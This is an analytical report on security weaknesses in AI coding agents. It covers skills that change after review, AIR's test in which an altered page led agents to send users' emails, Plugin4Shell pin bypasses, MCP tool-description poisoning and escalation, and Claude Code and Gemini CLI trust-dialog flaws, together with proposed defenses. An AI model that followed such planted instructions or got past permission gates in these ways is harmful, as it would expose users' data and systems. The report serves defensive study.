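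A loading check that screened only for malice would also pass many risky skills. In the same study, about one listing in five was judged benign but had high or critical exposure. Refusing them all would block much useful software, so action checks have to provide most of the protection against their misuse.

False alarms are another problem, because malicious skills are rare. In the January study, researchers confirmed malice in about one of every 27 skills flagged by the initial screening. Asking the user about every flagged skill each time it loaded would therefore worsen prompt fatigue. Screening skills once at installation and pinning the approved version would require far fewer prompts.

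## Skills and plugins that changed after review: two 2026 disclosures

Some permission gates exempt skill loading because the skill was approved at installation. That approval is enough only if the agent later follows the instructions that someone reviewed. Two 2026 reports from the security company AIR give reason to doubt that it will. In the first, the skill's files stayed the same but a web page they relied on changed. The second, Plugin4Shell, disclosed that four coding agents could install files other than the ones a reviewer had pinned.

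AIR sells protection against the problems it reports. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, describes AIR's product as a firewall that evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers. Other evidence supports the main finding of both reports, but AIR's figures for scale warrant more caution.

### The June test

AIR reported the first case in *The Story of Skills*, which Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, dates to June 22, 2026. AIR had written a skill that offered to build a landing page for a brand with one of Google's design tools. For setup, it referred the agent to documentation on a website that AIR controlled.

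At first, the link led to the tool's genuine documentation. A marketplace repository with 156 skills and around 36,000 GitHub stars accepted the skill after a few days, and AIR advertised it to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed it, AIR changed the linked page. According to The Hacker News (2026), the new version led agents to run a script that sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

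Li and colleagues analyze a case that matches this one. They call a skill that fetches its instructions when it runs "a pointer rather than a specification", so reviewing the skill doesn't show what the agent will eventually read. Because the change left no trace in the skill's own files, a second review of them would have found no more than the first.

The skill's wording also revealed little. Hoppe considers it the guide a competent author would write for a new tool whose documentation changes often. The problem was who controlled the site, which a reviewer could easily have missed.

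### Who verified the 26,000 agents

AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and that it counted them from the messages the script sent back. In one respect this is better evidence than the install counters discussed earlier, because AIR could count an agent only after it had loaded the skill and followed the new page. But AIR could have counted someone who used the skill in several sessions more than once, unless it removed duplicates.

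Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure. The Hacker News and Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, attribute it to AIR alone. The Hacker News adds that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. Hoppe traced the pull request, its review and the skill file, which was still public on September 23. These records support AIR's account of how the skill got into the marketplace, but they can't show how many agents used it.

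In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described the result more strongly, saying the company had "seized control of over 26,000 agents", although the script had only collected email addresses. A real attacker could have done more with the same opening, depending on what each agent could reach and which actions its gate allowed. The Hacker News doesn't report how many of the agents asked their users before running the script. Users who were asked could have refused, but the request probably looked like routine setup for a tool they wanted.

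### What a scan before installation can miss

AIR says every scanner it tried rated the skill safe, and independent testers have also found marketplace scanners unreliable. In the June test, the scanners examined only the submitted files, and the outside page the skill relied on was harmless when they ran, so better detection alone wouldn't have solved the problem. A scanner could flag every skill that relies on an outside page, but many of those skills are useful.

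Scanners also disagree about the files they do examine. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 listings in the OpenClaw ecosystem. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. By the study's reference standard, about 24 percent (weighted) of the listings that no scanner flagged should have been flagged.

Koc and colleagues found a similar pattern on ClawHub, where 81.9 percent of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Some of this disagreement is expected, since one scanner may look for known malware and another for risky instructions. Still, a clean result from a single scanner is weak grounds for letting a skill load unchecked from then on.

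### Plugin4Shell

A plugin packages several add-ons for an agent. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) introduces an open standard, published that August, for combining skills and MCP servers in one plugin. Someone who replaces a plugin can therefore replace an agent's instructions as well as its code.

A marketplace can keep a reviewed plugin from changing by pinning it to a commit, an exact snapshot of a code repository identified by a 40-character hash computed from its contents. On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install other code while the plugin still appeared pinned to the reviewed commit.

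The attack could work even if the marketplace was trustworthy. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the attacker could be a plugin's author, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, or a repository's new owner. AIR says repository takeovers have already affected 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents, but these figures are also self-reported.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on September 27:

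| Product | Fixed version | Public record |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a change that verifies plugin checkouts; AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry describes such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on August 4 that it would not patch the product |

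Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the industry's standard identifier for a flaw. This served users poorly because they had to update, yet Claude Code's release notes for 2.1.179 didn't mention the flaw. GitHub's documentation described a pinned install as immune to certain later changes in the repository, which is the protection AIR found missing.

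Google has left Gemini CLI unpatched because it has deprecated the product, but organizations and paying users still have access to it. Digital Matters advises users of every agent to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because an attack needs no action from a victim who already has the plugin. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a replacement could reach people who had installed a harmless version. AIR's headline uses "millions of agents affected" to mean vulnerable agents, not attacked ones.

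### Checking once and using later

Both cases involve a fault that programmers call time-of-check to time-of-use. Software checks something, then uses it later on the assumption that it is still the same. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls the pattern "checked once, trusted forever". One of its examples is a skill or plugin package whose signature the software verifies at installation and then relies on at every later use. Updates make this worse, because new versions of a skill inherit the trust that earlier ones built up, as *Agent Skill Security* (2026) points out. (MCP tool descriptions can also change after a user has approved them.)

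The version of a skill an agent selects can differ from the version it runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLifeBench*, reproduced an OpenClaw update in which the software selected a repaired skill but still ran the vulnerable version through a saved reference. The old version produced the document the user had asked for, along with version-control data that it should have left out. Both the selection record and the document looked correct, so neither would have revealed the problem.

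Agents differ greatly in how well they handle compromised skills on their own. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 60 tasks in which they could inspect skills, choose between versions and reload them. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 96.7 percent of the tasks without achieving the attacker's goal, compared with 56.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Both scored 82.0 percent on tasks that tested only their response to altered tool output. Across all the models, 103 of 840 runs with a compromised skill or workflow completed the user's task but also achieved the attacker's goal.

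### Hashing the content and verifying it at loading

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix for the vulnerability. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit it actually has and stops if that doesn't match the pin. This check doesn't interfere with legitimate updates, because a reviewed update comes with a new pin.

Pinning takes more work. A pinned plugin doesn't receive security fixes until someone reviews the new version and changes the pin, and a team with thirty plugins has to keep repeating that review. Trent recommends turning off automatic plugin updates wherever verification is incomplete. This is sensible for agents that have no fix, but it leaves known flaws in place for longer. The agent itself should still update, since Claude Code and Codex users received the fix that way.

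A comparison at installation also misses later changes to the files. The self-altering skills in Ning and colleagues' experiment, for example, changed only once an agent had started using them. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIGIL, a system that repeats the comparison whenever a skill loads, without needing to prompt anyone. Every skill has to pass through one loader, which compares its hash with a tamper-evident record of the approved version and applies the approved permissions before the text enters the model's context.

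The checks add little delay. Local verification adds at most 0.495 milliseconds, and consulting the record takes between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the database. The greater burden is on authors, who can't change an approved version without a new audit by a committee of reviewers, even to correct a typo or make an urgent security fix.

In tests with 1,079 real skills, SIGIL caught all tampering with files on the user's machine, as a hash comparison should. Its accuracy was 95.1 percent for skills that their publisher or the registry altered after approval. Neither result covers AIR's June test. That skill's hash would have matched at every load, so SIGIL's protection would have depended on its auditors rejecting the outside link or on the skill's permissions limiting what happened next.

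Hashes can also help after something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested each recovery method on 77 faults with two small Qwen models, for a total of 154 evaluations per method. An evaluation succeeded if the next task produced a useful result without the specified harm.

| Recovery method | Successful evaluations |
| :- | :- |
| Model diagnoses the fault from logs and version metadata | 76 of 154 |
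| Model also sees records of which code actually ran | 101 of 154 |
| Fixed rule compares hashes and saved references | 100 of 154 |
| Software restores approved versions and restarts | 107 of 154 |

The fixed rule did about as well as the better-informed model, and it interfered less with tasks where nothing was wrong. For this job, a simple comparison in ordinary software seems better than asking a small model for a diagnosis, though stronger models might do better.

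### Forbidding or pinning outside instructions

A gate could have stopped the June test at loading by refusing any skill that fetches further instructions, but it would also have blocked many legitimate skills. A skill for a fast-changing tool often refers the agent to current documentation because a copy would soon be wrong. Under a ban, the author would have to include a copy and update the skill whenever the tool changed. If the author fell behind, the agent might install outdated software with known flaws.

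Pinning the outside page is less drastic. The reviewer records a hash of the page, and the agent stops if the page no longer matches. This works well for a versioned file that doesn't change once published. But ordinary web pages change for trivial reasons, such as a new date in the footer, and each change would disable the skill until someone reviewed the page again. If the page included instructions to read other pages, the reviewer would have to pin those too.

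The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation already warns about skills that fetch material from outside addresses, because that material can change after vetting. A warning doesn't hinder legitimate updates, but the user must predict at installation what a page will contain months later. An action check on downloads and installations evaluates a specific request instead, but only after the model has read the new instructions.

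### Asking again after a change

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a skill stay fixed for the session once loaded. If the agent tries to edit the skill, a person must approve or reject the change, and the software logs the decision with the skill's hashes from before and after. An approved edit creates a new version, which must be verified before the next session. Claude Code and Gemini CLI can pick up edited skills partway through a session. The stricter rule would inconvenience people writing skills, who may want to test a correction immediately.

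A gate could tie the user's approval to a skill's hash rather than its name. The loader would run without a prompt as long as the hash matched, and the user would see one prompt after each change. Someone with 20 skills that each changed once a month would get about 20 prompts a month, far fewer than with a prompt at every load. The prompt should show what changed, because a user who sees only the skill's name can't judge an edit.

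This would work less well for skills that change several times a day, such as ones the user is still writing. It seems reasonable to exempt the user's working folder from the repeated prompts, provided the agent can't write to that folder without approval.

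## MCP: tool descriptions that load without a tool call

A hash check at loading works because every skill has to pass through a loader. Under MCP, tool descriptions usually reach the model without such a step. The agent's software collects them from each server it connects to and puts them in the model's context, so a permission check that covers only tool calls doesn't apply to them. Gemini CLI's developers had to write a rule to let skills load in plan mode, but tool descriptions needed no such rule because their exemption follows from the protocol's design.

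### How a description reaches the model

An MCP server offers tools, such as ones that query a database or send messages. The client is the part of an agent that talks to servers. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and a year later one directory listed more than 18,000 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

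Under the official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool, including its description. The agent's software adds these definitions to the model's context, often in the system prompt. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. The gate acts just before this second request, after the model has read the descriptions.

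An MCP client lists a server's tools before it calls one. Older accounts begin with a handshake between client and server, but a July 2026 revision removed that step (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

The user chooses to connect the server, which resembles installing a skill, and this may be the only approval the tool descriptions ever get. The descriptions also reach the model more routinely than a skill's instructions, because they are normally in the context from the start, whatever the user asks for. A deny rule on a tool blocks calls to it but doesn't remove its description unless the client also leaves the tool off the list it gives the model.

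With tool search, most descriptions instead arrive through a tool call that a permission check could examine. But Claude Code, for one, doesn't require permission for that call.

### Poisoning, later changes and escalation

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection in which someone places instructions in a tool's description, and the model follows them as if they were part of the tool's documentation. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) note in *MCP-DPT* that the harm can come through other, legitimate tools, so the poisoned tool doesn't have to run. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, human reviewers may be unable to see the instructions that the model reads.

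A description can also mislead without giving any instructions. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes exaggerated claims in its definition of poisoning because they can lead a model to choose one tool over better ones and so send business to a paid service. Such claims differ little from ordinary marketing. In one of the paper's examples, a documentation tool's glowing description could lead an agent to use that tool even when the user had asked for a competitor's.

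A second problem is a change after approval. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, call this a rug pull: a provider offers a harmless tool, waits until users trust it and then alters it. The change may affect the description, or only the code on the server, in which case the description looks the same as before. This is the problem that plugin pinning is meant to solve, except that a tool on a remote server leaves no files on the user's machine to pin. (Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonating a trusted tool, so their claims about preventing it don't carry over directly.)

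The third problem is escalation, in which one server's text leads the agent to use another server's more powerful tool. Suppose a user connects a currency converter and a server that sends email from a company account, and allows the email tool for the rest of the session. The converter's description could then influence who receives the company's emails. The email tool would work as designed, and the gate would let the call through because the user had already allowed that tool. The converter might not appear in a log of tool calls, because it never ran.

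Reviewing each server separately can't rule this out. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes risk as a property of the session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The danger of an email search tool, for example, depends partly on whether the agent also reads untrusted text and can send data out.

### How often agents follow poisoned descriptions

MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark that Huang and colleagues summarize, tested 20 agents on 1,312 cases built from 45 live servers. The attack succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against the most susceptible agent, which ran OpenAI's o1-mini. Every agent refused fewer than 3 percent of the cases.

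The first figure is a maximum. The second doesn't mean that the attack succeeded in the other 97 percent, because an agent can also overlook an instruction or fail to carry it out. The models are old by now. Still, the refusal rates suggest that the models of 2025 were rarely suspicious of a tool's description.

Huang and colleagues first listed 57 threats to MCP systems and scored the severity of each out of 50. Tool poisoning scored 46.5, although they acknowledge that the scores are subjective. In November 2025 they tested seven clients with four kinds of poisoned tool, designed to make the agent read sensitive files, log the user's activity, show a deceptive link or run a script from the internet.

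They rated a result safe if something prevented the attack, partial if it went ahead with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it succeeded undetected. The table shows the number of each rating, along with two of the features they assessed.

| Client | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe | Checks descriptions | Shows a call's arguments |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Desktop | Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partly |
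| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partly |
| Continue | Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partly |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Partly |
| Cline | Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Partly | Fully |
| Langflow | Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | No | Poorly |
| Cursor | Several | 0 | 0 | 4 | No | Poorly |

Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, and rank Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure.

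Neither conclusion follows clearly from the counts. Three other clients did as well as Claude Desktop, and Cline had an unsafe result. The three clients that ran only Sonnet 4.5 had identical totals, although each fell short on a different attack. Cursor did far worse, but it ran other models, so the test can't separate the client's effect from the model's. Huang and colleagues attribute several safe results to the model refusing.

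Some individual ratings also need careful interpretation. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the deceptive-link test because they run in a terminal, which couldn't show such a link. Cursor and Cline ran the outside script when explicitly instructed to, so those results are weaker evidence of what a description can do by itself.

The column on checking descriptions is more informative. Five of the seven clients accepted descriptions without checking them for harmful content, and the other two checked them only partly. Most of the protection therefore came after the text had reached the model. All seven clients have probably changed since, so the results are a poor guide to choosing one today.

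### Where the defenses sit

In April 2026, Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorted 49 attacks by the part of an MCP system that could stop each one first, then judged which of 13 existing defenses covered each attack. They counted a defense as covering an attack if it was in a position to detect, block or limit the attack, but they didn't test whether the defense would succeed.

By this standard, tool poisoning is well covered, with 11 of the 13 defenses addressing it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign the main responsibility to registries, the directories that distribute servers, because a registry can inspect a tool's description before anyone connects to the server.

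Far fewer defenses cover attacks that involve several tools. None covers control-flow hijacking, in which misleading text diverts an agent partway through a multi-step task. At most one covers deceptive promotion, and at most one covers attacks that spread from tool to tool, the category closest to escalation between servers. Only two of the 13 defenses work by protecting the model's choice of tool, the step a poisoned description affects.

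Rug pulls are harder to assess. Rostamzadeh and colleagues use one as their main example of why a system needs a second line of defense, since only the harmless version goes through the registry. But neither rug pulls nor privilege escalation is listed separately among the 49 attacks. Their percentages also call for caution, because the summary lists one product, ToolHive, as covering every registry attack, while the detailed table marks it as not covering tool poisoning.

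The general pattern is more reliable than the percentages. Developers have concentrated on inspecting tools and have done less to protect the host, the application that runs the model and connects it to servers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend stronger policy checks and narrower permissions in the host. A loading check would also fit there, because every tool definition passes through the host on its way to the model.

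### What the specification says about approval and changes

MCP's specification marks requirements with "must" and recommendations with "should". It recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show a call's arguments before sending them. For tool definitions, it recommends that users be able to see which tools the model has, but it doesn't require clients to show the full descriptions, get approval for them or ask again when they change.

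A server can announce that its list of tools has changed. Under the July 2026 rules, the client must subscribe to get these notices, and even then the server is advised, but not required, to send them. The notice in the specification's example doesn't identify the tool or the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. It is also unclear whether rewording one description counts as a change to the list.

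The tool list now comes with a lifetime, during which the client can reuse its saved copy. In one example, it is 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes). The lifetime helps a client stay up to date but provides no security, because the next copy may contain different instructions and the specification doesn't require the client to treat them as new.

Under the specification, a server also must not vary its tool list between connections, which should mean that a reviewer and a user get the same text. But it may vary the list with the credentials in a request, so people with different accounts can legitimately get different tools. A hostile server can also ignore the rule.

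A client could also apply a grant to the wrong server if it stores the grant under the tool's name alone. Model Context Protocol recommends unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The protocol suggests adding a server identifier to each name, but warns against using the server's own stated name, because that may not be unique either.

### Labels that servers write about themselves

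A definition can include labels, which MCP calls annotations, that describe how the tool behaves. Four of them bear on risk:

| Label | What it means when true | Assumed if missing |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
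| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or content | True |

The defaults are cautious, but the server writes the labels, and "an untrusted server can lie," as Model Context Protocol's March post puts it. The specification therefore requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

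That works well enough for a company that runs its own servers, because it can check that a tool really is read-only before skipping the confirmation prompt. But most clients trust any installed server, according to the March post. They then treat a read-only label from a stranger's server the same as one from the company's own. Gemini CLI's plan mode is a little more careful, since it admits MCP tools with this label but still asks for confirmation by default.

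Even an accurate `readOnlyHint` doesn't protect against a poisoned tool description, because the hint describes what happens when the tool runs and the description affects the model before then. The currency converter in the earlier example could be accurately labeled read-only.

New tool labels might help with escalation, and five proposals were open in March 2026. One idea was to mark tools that expose the agent to untrusted content. After such a tool ran, the client could require approval for any action that might send data out. But if the client started checking for exposure only when a tool ran, it would miss a poisoned description, which loads without a tool call. The post recommends sandboxes or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

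### Signed definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). The provider signs each tool's definition with a private key, and any change to the definition requires a new signed version.

When a client receives a tool definition, it checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then looks for an earlier approval, and prompts the user if the tool is new, the version is newer, or the content no longer matches the stored hash even though the version number is unchanged. If the user agrees, the client records the version, hash and permissions.

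Signing tool descriptions would protect well against altered descriptions and against impostors, who can't produce the real provider's signature. It wouldn't stop a provider from signing a poisoned description, because a signature shows who wrote the text, not whether it is safe.

ETDI can also miss changes to a server's code. The tool definition can include a hash of the server's interface specification, which lists the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. If the provider changes that interface, the hash changes and the user has to approve the tool again. But a server could start keeping copies of the documents it receives without changing its interface, and the old signature would remain valid.

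To prevent privilege escalation, Bhatt and colleagues suggest tracking the chain of calls in a session and stopping a tool with few privileges from invoking one with more. This makes sense when one tool's call leads to another. In the email example, though, the converter influences the model without running, so the chain contains only the email tool and no less privileged caller to compare it with.

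Bhatt and colleagues built a demonstration of ETDI but report no tests against attacks, so the case for it rests on its design. They expect adoption to be difficult because providers would have to manage keys and users would face more prompts. If only some providers signed their tools, a client that refused unsigned tools would lose access to many useful servers, while a client that accepted them could easily be attacked through those tools.

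### Descriptions generated from the code

Ye and colleagues would replace the provider's description with a new one based on the tool's source code. Their system, TRUSTDESC, first finds the code the tool actually uses. A language model writes a description from that code, with comments removed so they can't influence the result. An agent then tests the description's claims by running the tool, and the system deletes any that turn out to be false.

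For example, the first draft of one spreadsheet tool's description stated that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so the system corrected the description to require the sign.

The evaluation covered 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1 percent of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7 percent with the generated ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. Half of the tasks came from the generated descriptions, which may have slightly favored those descriptions. The result is still good evidence that replacing the descriptions doesn't make tools harder to use. With the cheapest commercial model, each description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to generate.

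The security evidence is more limited. Ye and colleagues applied the system to seven publicly known poisoned tools, and none of the new descriptions contained the harmful instructions or misleading terms. They checked this by reading the descriptions and did not measure how agents acted on them. When an attacker adapted to the system over 15 rounds, agents chose the altered tool between 44.7 and 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

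TRUSTDESC has two large limits. It needs the source code, which rules out most remote servers, and it assumes the code isn't openly malicious. Ye and colleagues argue that malware scanners already deal with malicious code, so attackers prefer to use tool descriptions. But if descriptions became safe, some attackers would presumably go back to malicious code.

The approach takes advantage of a difference between tools and skills. A tool's description should only explain what the tool does, so software can replace it with a plainer one and lose little. A skill exists to tell the agent what to do, and often there is no code to reconstruct it from. A loading check can therefore be stricter with tool descriptions, and could reasonably reject any that give instructions about other tools, except in a few legitimate cases, such as tools designed to work together.

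### Showing the full text and asking again

The simplest fix is for the client to show the user each full tool description before the model reads it, and to ask for approval again whenever the text changes. This needs no signatures or source code, and it would work with remote servers. Huang and colleagues recommend displaying full descriptions and arguments before a tool runs, but that is too late to prevent poisoning because the model has already read the description. The user would have to approve the descriptions when the client receives the tool list.

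Current displays fall well short of this. Huang and colleagues found that Cline and Claude Code showed descriptions on a setup page but made them hard to find later. Claude Desktop and Cline included every argument in their approval prompts, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. A useful display would also have to show any text that the model receives but users normally can't see.

The amount of text is a more serious obstacle. In the typical five-service setup that Anthropic describes, the tool definitions are roughly as long as a short novel, and hardly anyone will read that much before connecting a service. An automated scan could pick out passages that mention other tools, private files or the user's credentials, and the prompt could show those first. The scan would miss some cases, so the user would also need a way to open the rest of the text.

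Later changes are easier to handle. Tying approval to a hash, as suggested earlier for skills, would work here too if the hash also covered the argument descriptions and labels. Most changes would be a sentence or two. When a tool's text changes, the client could also cancel any grant for that tool, since the user gave it based on the old text. For servers a company runs itself, an administrator could approve each new version once for everybody.

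An approved description can still have unforeseen effects, particularly alongside other servers, and a remote server's code can change while its description stays the same. The powerful tools therefore need their own action checks. In the email example, a prompt showing the recipients before each message is sent would give the user a chance to notice an unfamiliar address, even if the converter's description had seemed harmless.

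## Project files that changed the gate: Claude Code and Gemini CLI advisories

Most of the weaknesses described so far leave one fallback, checking a risky call just before it runs. This works only if the loaded material can't alter the check. But permission gates read their rules from settings files, and a project folder can contain its own settings alongside its skills and list of MCP servers. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and Google patched flaws that let such files take effect before anyone had agreed to trust them.

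### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Folder trust is a prompt that an agent shows the first time a user opens it in a project. Until the user accepts, the agent holds back some or all of the project's configuration. Teams keep shared settings in the repository so that every colleague gets the same setup, and it would be a nuisance if the agent never loaded them. But developers also often open code written by strangers, so loading everything automatically would be reckless.

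According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI's dialog lists the commands, MCP servers, hooks and skills in the folder, along with any project settings that override the user's own. It also flags settings that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. The user gives one answer for everything listed. If the user declines, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and environment variables (named values that programs read when they start), connects to no MCP servers and prompts the user before every tool call.

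Google doesn't include skills among the features that this restricted mode turns off, although the dialog lists them. IBM's agent Bob has a very similar restricted mode, but IBM's *Workspace trust* specifies that this mode doesn't load a project's skills. Mistral's agent, Vibe, ignores all of a project's configuration until the user trusts the folder. Vibe's dialog doesn't analyze the files, so users have to review them.

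Claude Code applies a project's allow rules and its settings that open additional directories only after the user trusts the project. The trust dialog lists both before the user accepts. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

The products also differ in how much one trust decision covers. In Claude Code, trusting a repository doesn't cover another repository nested inside it. Gemini CLI lets the user trust a parent folder and everything below it. That suits someone who keeps all their own projects in one folder, but if they later download a stranger's project there, it is trusted without a prompt.

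Gemini CLI prompts for trust only once per folder, so a later commit can add a hook or a server to a project the user already trusts. A skill that changes after review poses the same problem. In Claude Code, such a change can take effect during a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code monitors its settings files and applies most edits without a restart, including edits to permissions and hooks.

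### How a settings file differs from a skill's grant

A skill's `allowed-tools` grant in Claude Code ends with the user's next message, and deny and ask rules override it. A settings file can affect the whole session and every later session in the same folder. It can select a permission mode, register hooks and approve servers, so it can change how the gate treats calls unrelated to any skill.

It also works whether or not the model follows harmful instructions, because ordinary software reads the settings file. Experiments such as Skill-Inject measure how often a model follows such instructions, but even a model that refused all of them would offer no protection if the software had already acted on the file.

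The order of the startup steps therefore matters. If an agent reads a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, those settings can affect what happens before the user answers, or whether the question appears at all.

### CVE-2025-59536: project code that ran before the answer

According to *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), an entry in the CVE Program's public register of software flaws, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from a project before the user accepted the trust dialog. The user only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. The entry lists the severity as 8.7 out of 10.

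Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point Research, which reported the flaw, explain its cause in *Caught in the Hook*. Starting an MCP server on the user's machine means running a command, so Claude Code normally asks first. Project settings could approve servers in advance, so that a new colleague didn't have to set up the team's database and GitHub tools by hand. But the repository also supplied the list of servers. A stranger's project could therefore contain both a command and the approval to run it, and Claude Code acted on that approval before the user had answered the dialog.

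Check Point reported the flaw on September 3, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on September 22. Servers now wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings. Users with automatic updates received the fix.

An earlier report from Check Point concerned hooks. In that case Claude Code did wait for an answer, but the question was misleading. According to GitLab's advisory database, the dialog for trusting a project's files didn't make clear that accepting would let Claude Code execute some of them without further confirmation. Anthropic reworded the warning, which helps people who read it, but they still have to judge every hook in the project with one answer.

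In the third reported problem, which Anthropic fixed in December 2025, a project's settings could expose the user's access key before the user had trusted the folder. Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user has done so. All three problems came from treating project configuration as harmless background information. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that developers tend to do the same in code review, where they rarely examine configuration files as closely as the program itself.

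### CVE-2026-33068: a setting that removed the question

A Claude Code flaw published in March 2026 is the clearest example of a project file changing the gate. *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that versions earlier than 2.1.53 determined the session's permission mode, partly from the project's settings, before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A project could select `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all prompts, and the dialog would silently fail to appear.

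The user could then be working in Claude Code's most permissive mode without having agreed to anything. The entry rates the severity at 7.7, somewhat lower than the earlier flaw's, and classifies the cause as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision."

Version 2.1.53 fixed the missing dialog, but a project could still select `bypassPermissions` mode. According to Anthropic, the mode took effect from any settings file until version 2.1.257. The later change is the stronger protection because ignoring the setting protects even users who accept the dialog without reading it.

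### GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g: Gemini CLI with nobody to ask

Many teams run agents on servers, for example to review each proposed code change, with nobody present to answer a trust dialog. Before version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder in these cases and loaded its configuration and environment variables.

That was convenient for a team's own code, but an agent reviewing a stranger's contribution works in a folder that contains the stranger's files. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory of April 24, explains that malicious environment variables in such a folder could lead the server to run an attacker's code. The sandbox didn't prevent this because, according to the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the code could run on the host machine before the sandbox started.

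The advisory also covers a second flaw in how Gemini CLI applied the allowlist, the user's list of tools and commands that may run. In yolo mode, Gemini CLI ignored the list's finer limits, so an entry that permitted only `echo` actually permitted any shell command. If the agent was reading untrusted text, prompt injection could make it run commands the user had meant to exclude.

In this second case, the gate didn't enforce an allowlist that was in the user's own settings, so no project file was involved in changing the gate. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for agents that sort bug reports from the public, so some of the people most exposed had followed its advice.

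Both flaws affected all stable versions before 0.39.1 and the preview release 0.40.0-preview.2. Versions before 0.1.22 of Google's `run-gemini-cli` action, which runs the agent in GitHub's automation service, were also affected. The advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation when the CVE Program published its entry in June, and had listed none for CVE-2025-59536 either.

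Google's fix requires explicit trust in runs without a user and enforces the allowlist in yolo mode. Many workflows received the fix automatically because the action downloads the newest Gemini CLI by default. Teams that had pinned an older version had to update it themselves, which is a drawback of pinning the agent rather than its skills.

The new rule leaves much of the responsibility to whoever writes the workflow. OSV recommends setting a variable that marks the workspace as trusted if the inputs come from trusted colleagues, and hardening the workflow before setting it if they come from strangers. Gemini CLI still loads a stranger's configuration once the variable is set, so the workflow's safety depends entirely on the hardening.

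It is also unclear how widely the requirement applies. Google says folder trust is off by default and that, when it is on, a run in an untrusted folder stops with an error. But the advisory treats every automated run without folder trust as needing review. Anyone running Gemini CLI on strangers' code should probably turn folder trust on explicitly. They should also check the variable's name for their version, because it is `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the advisory and `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the current documentation.

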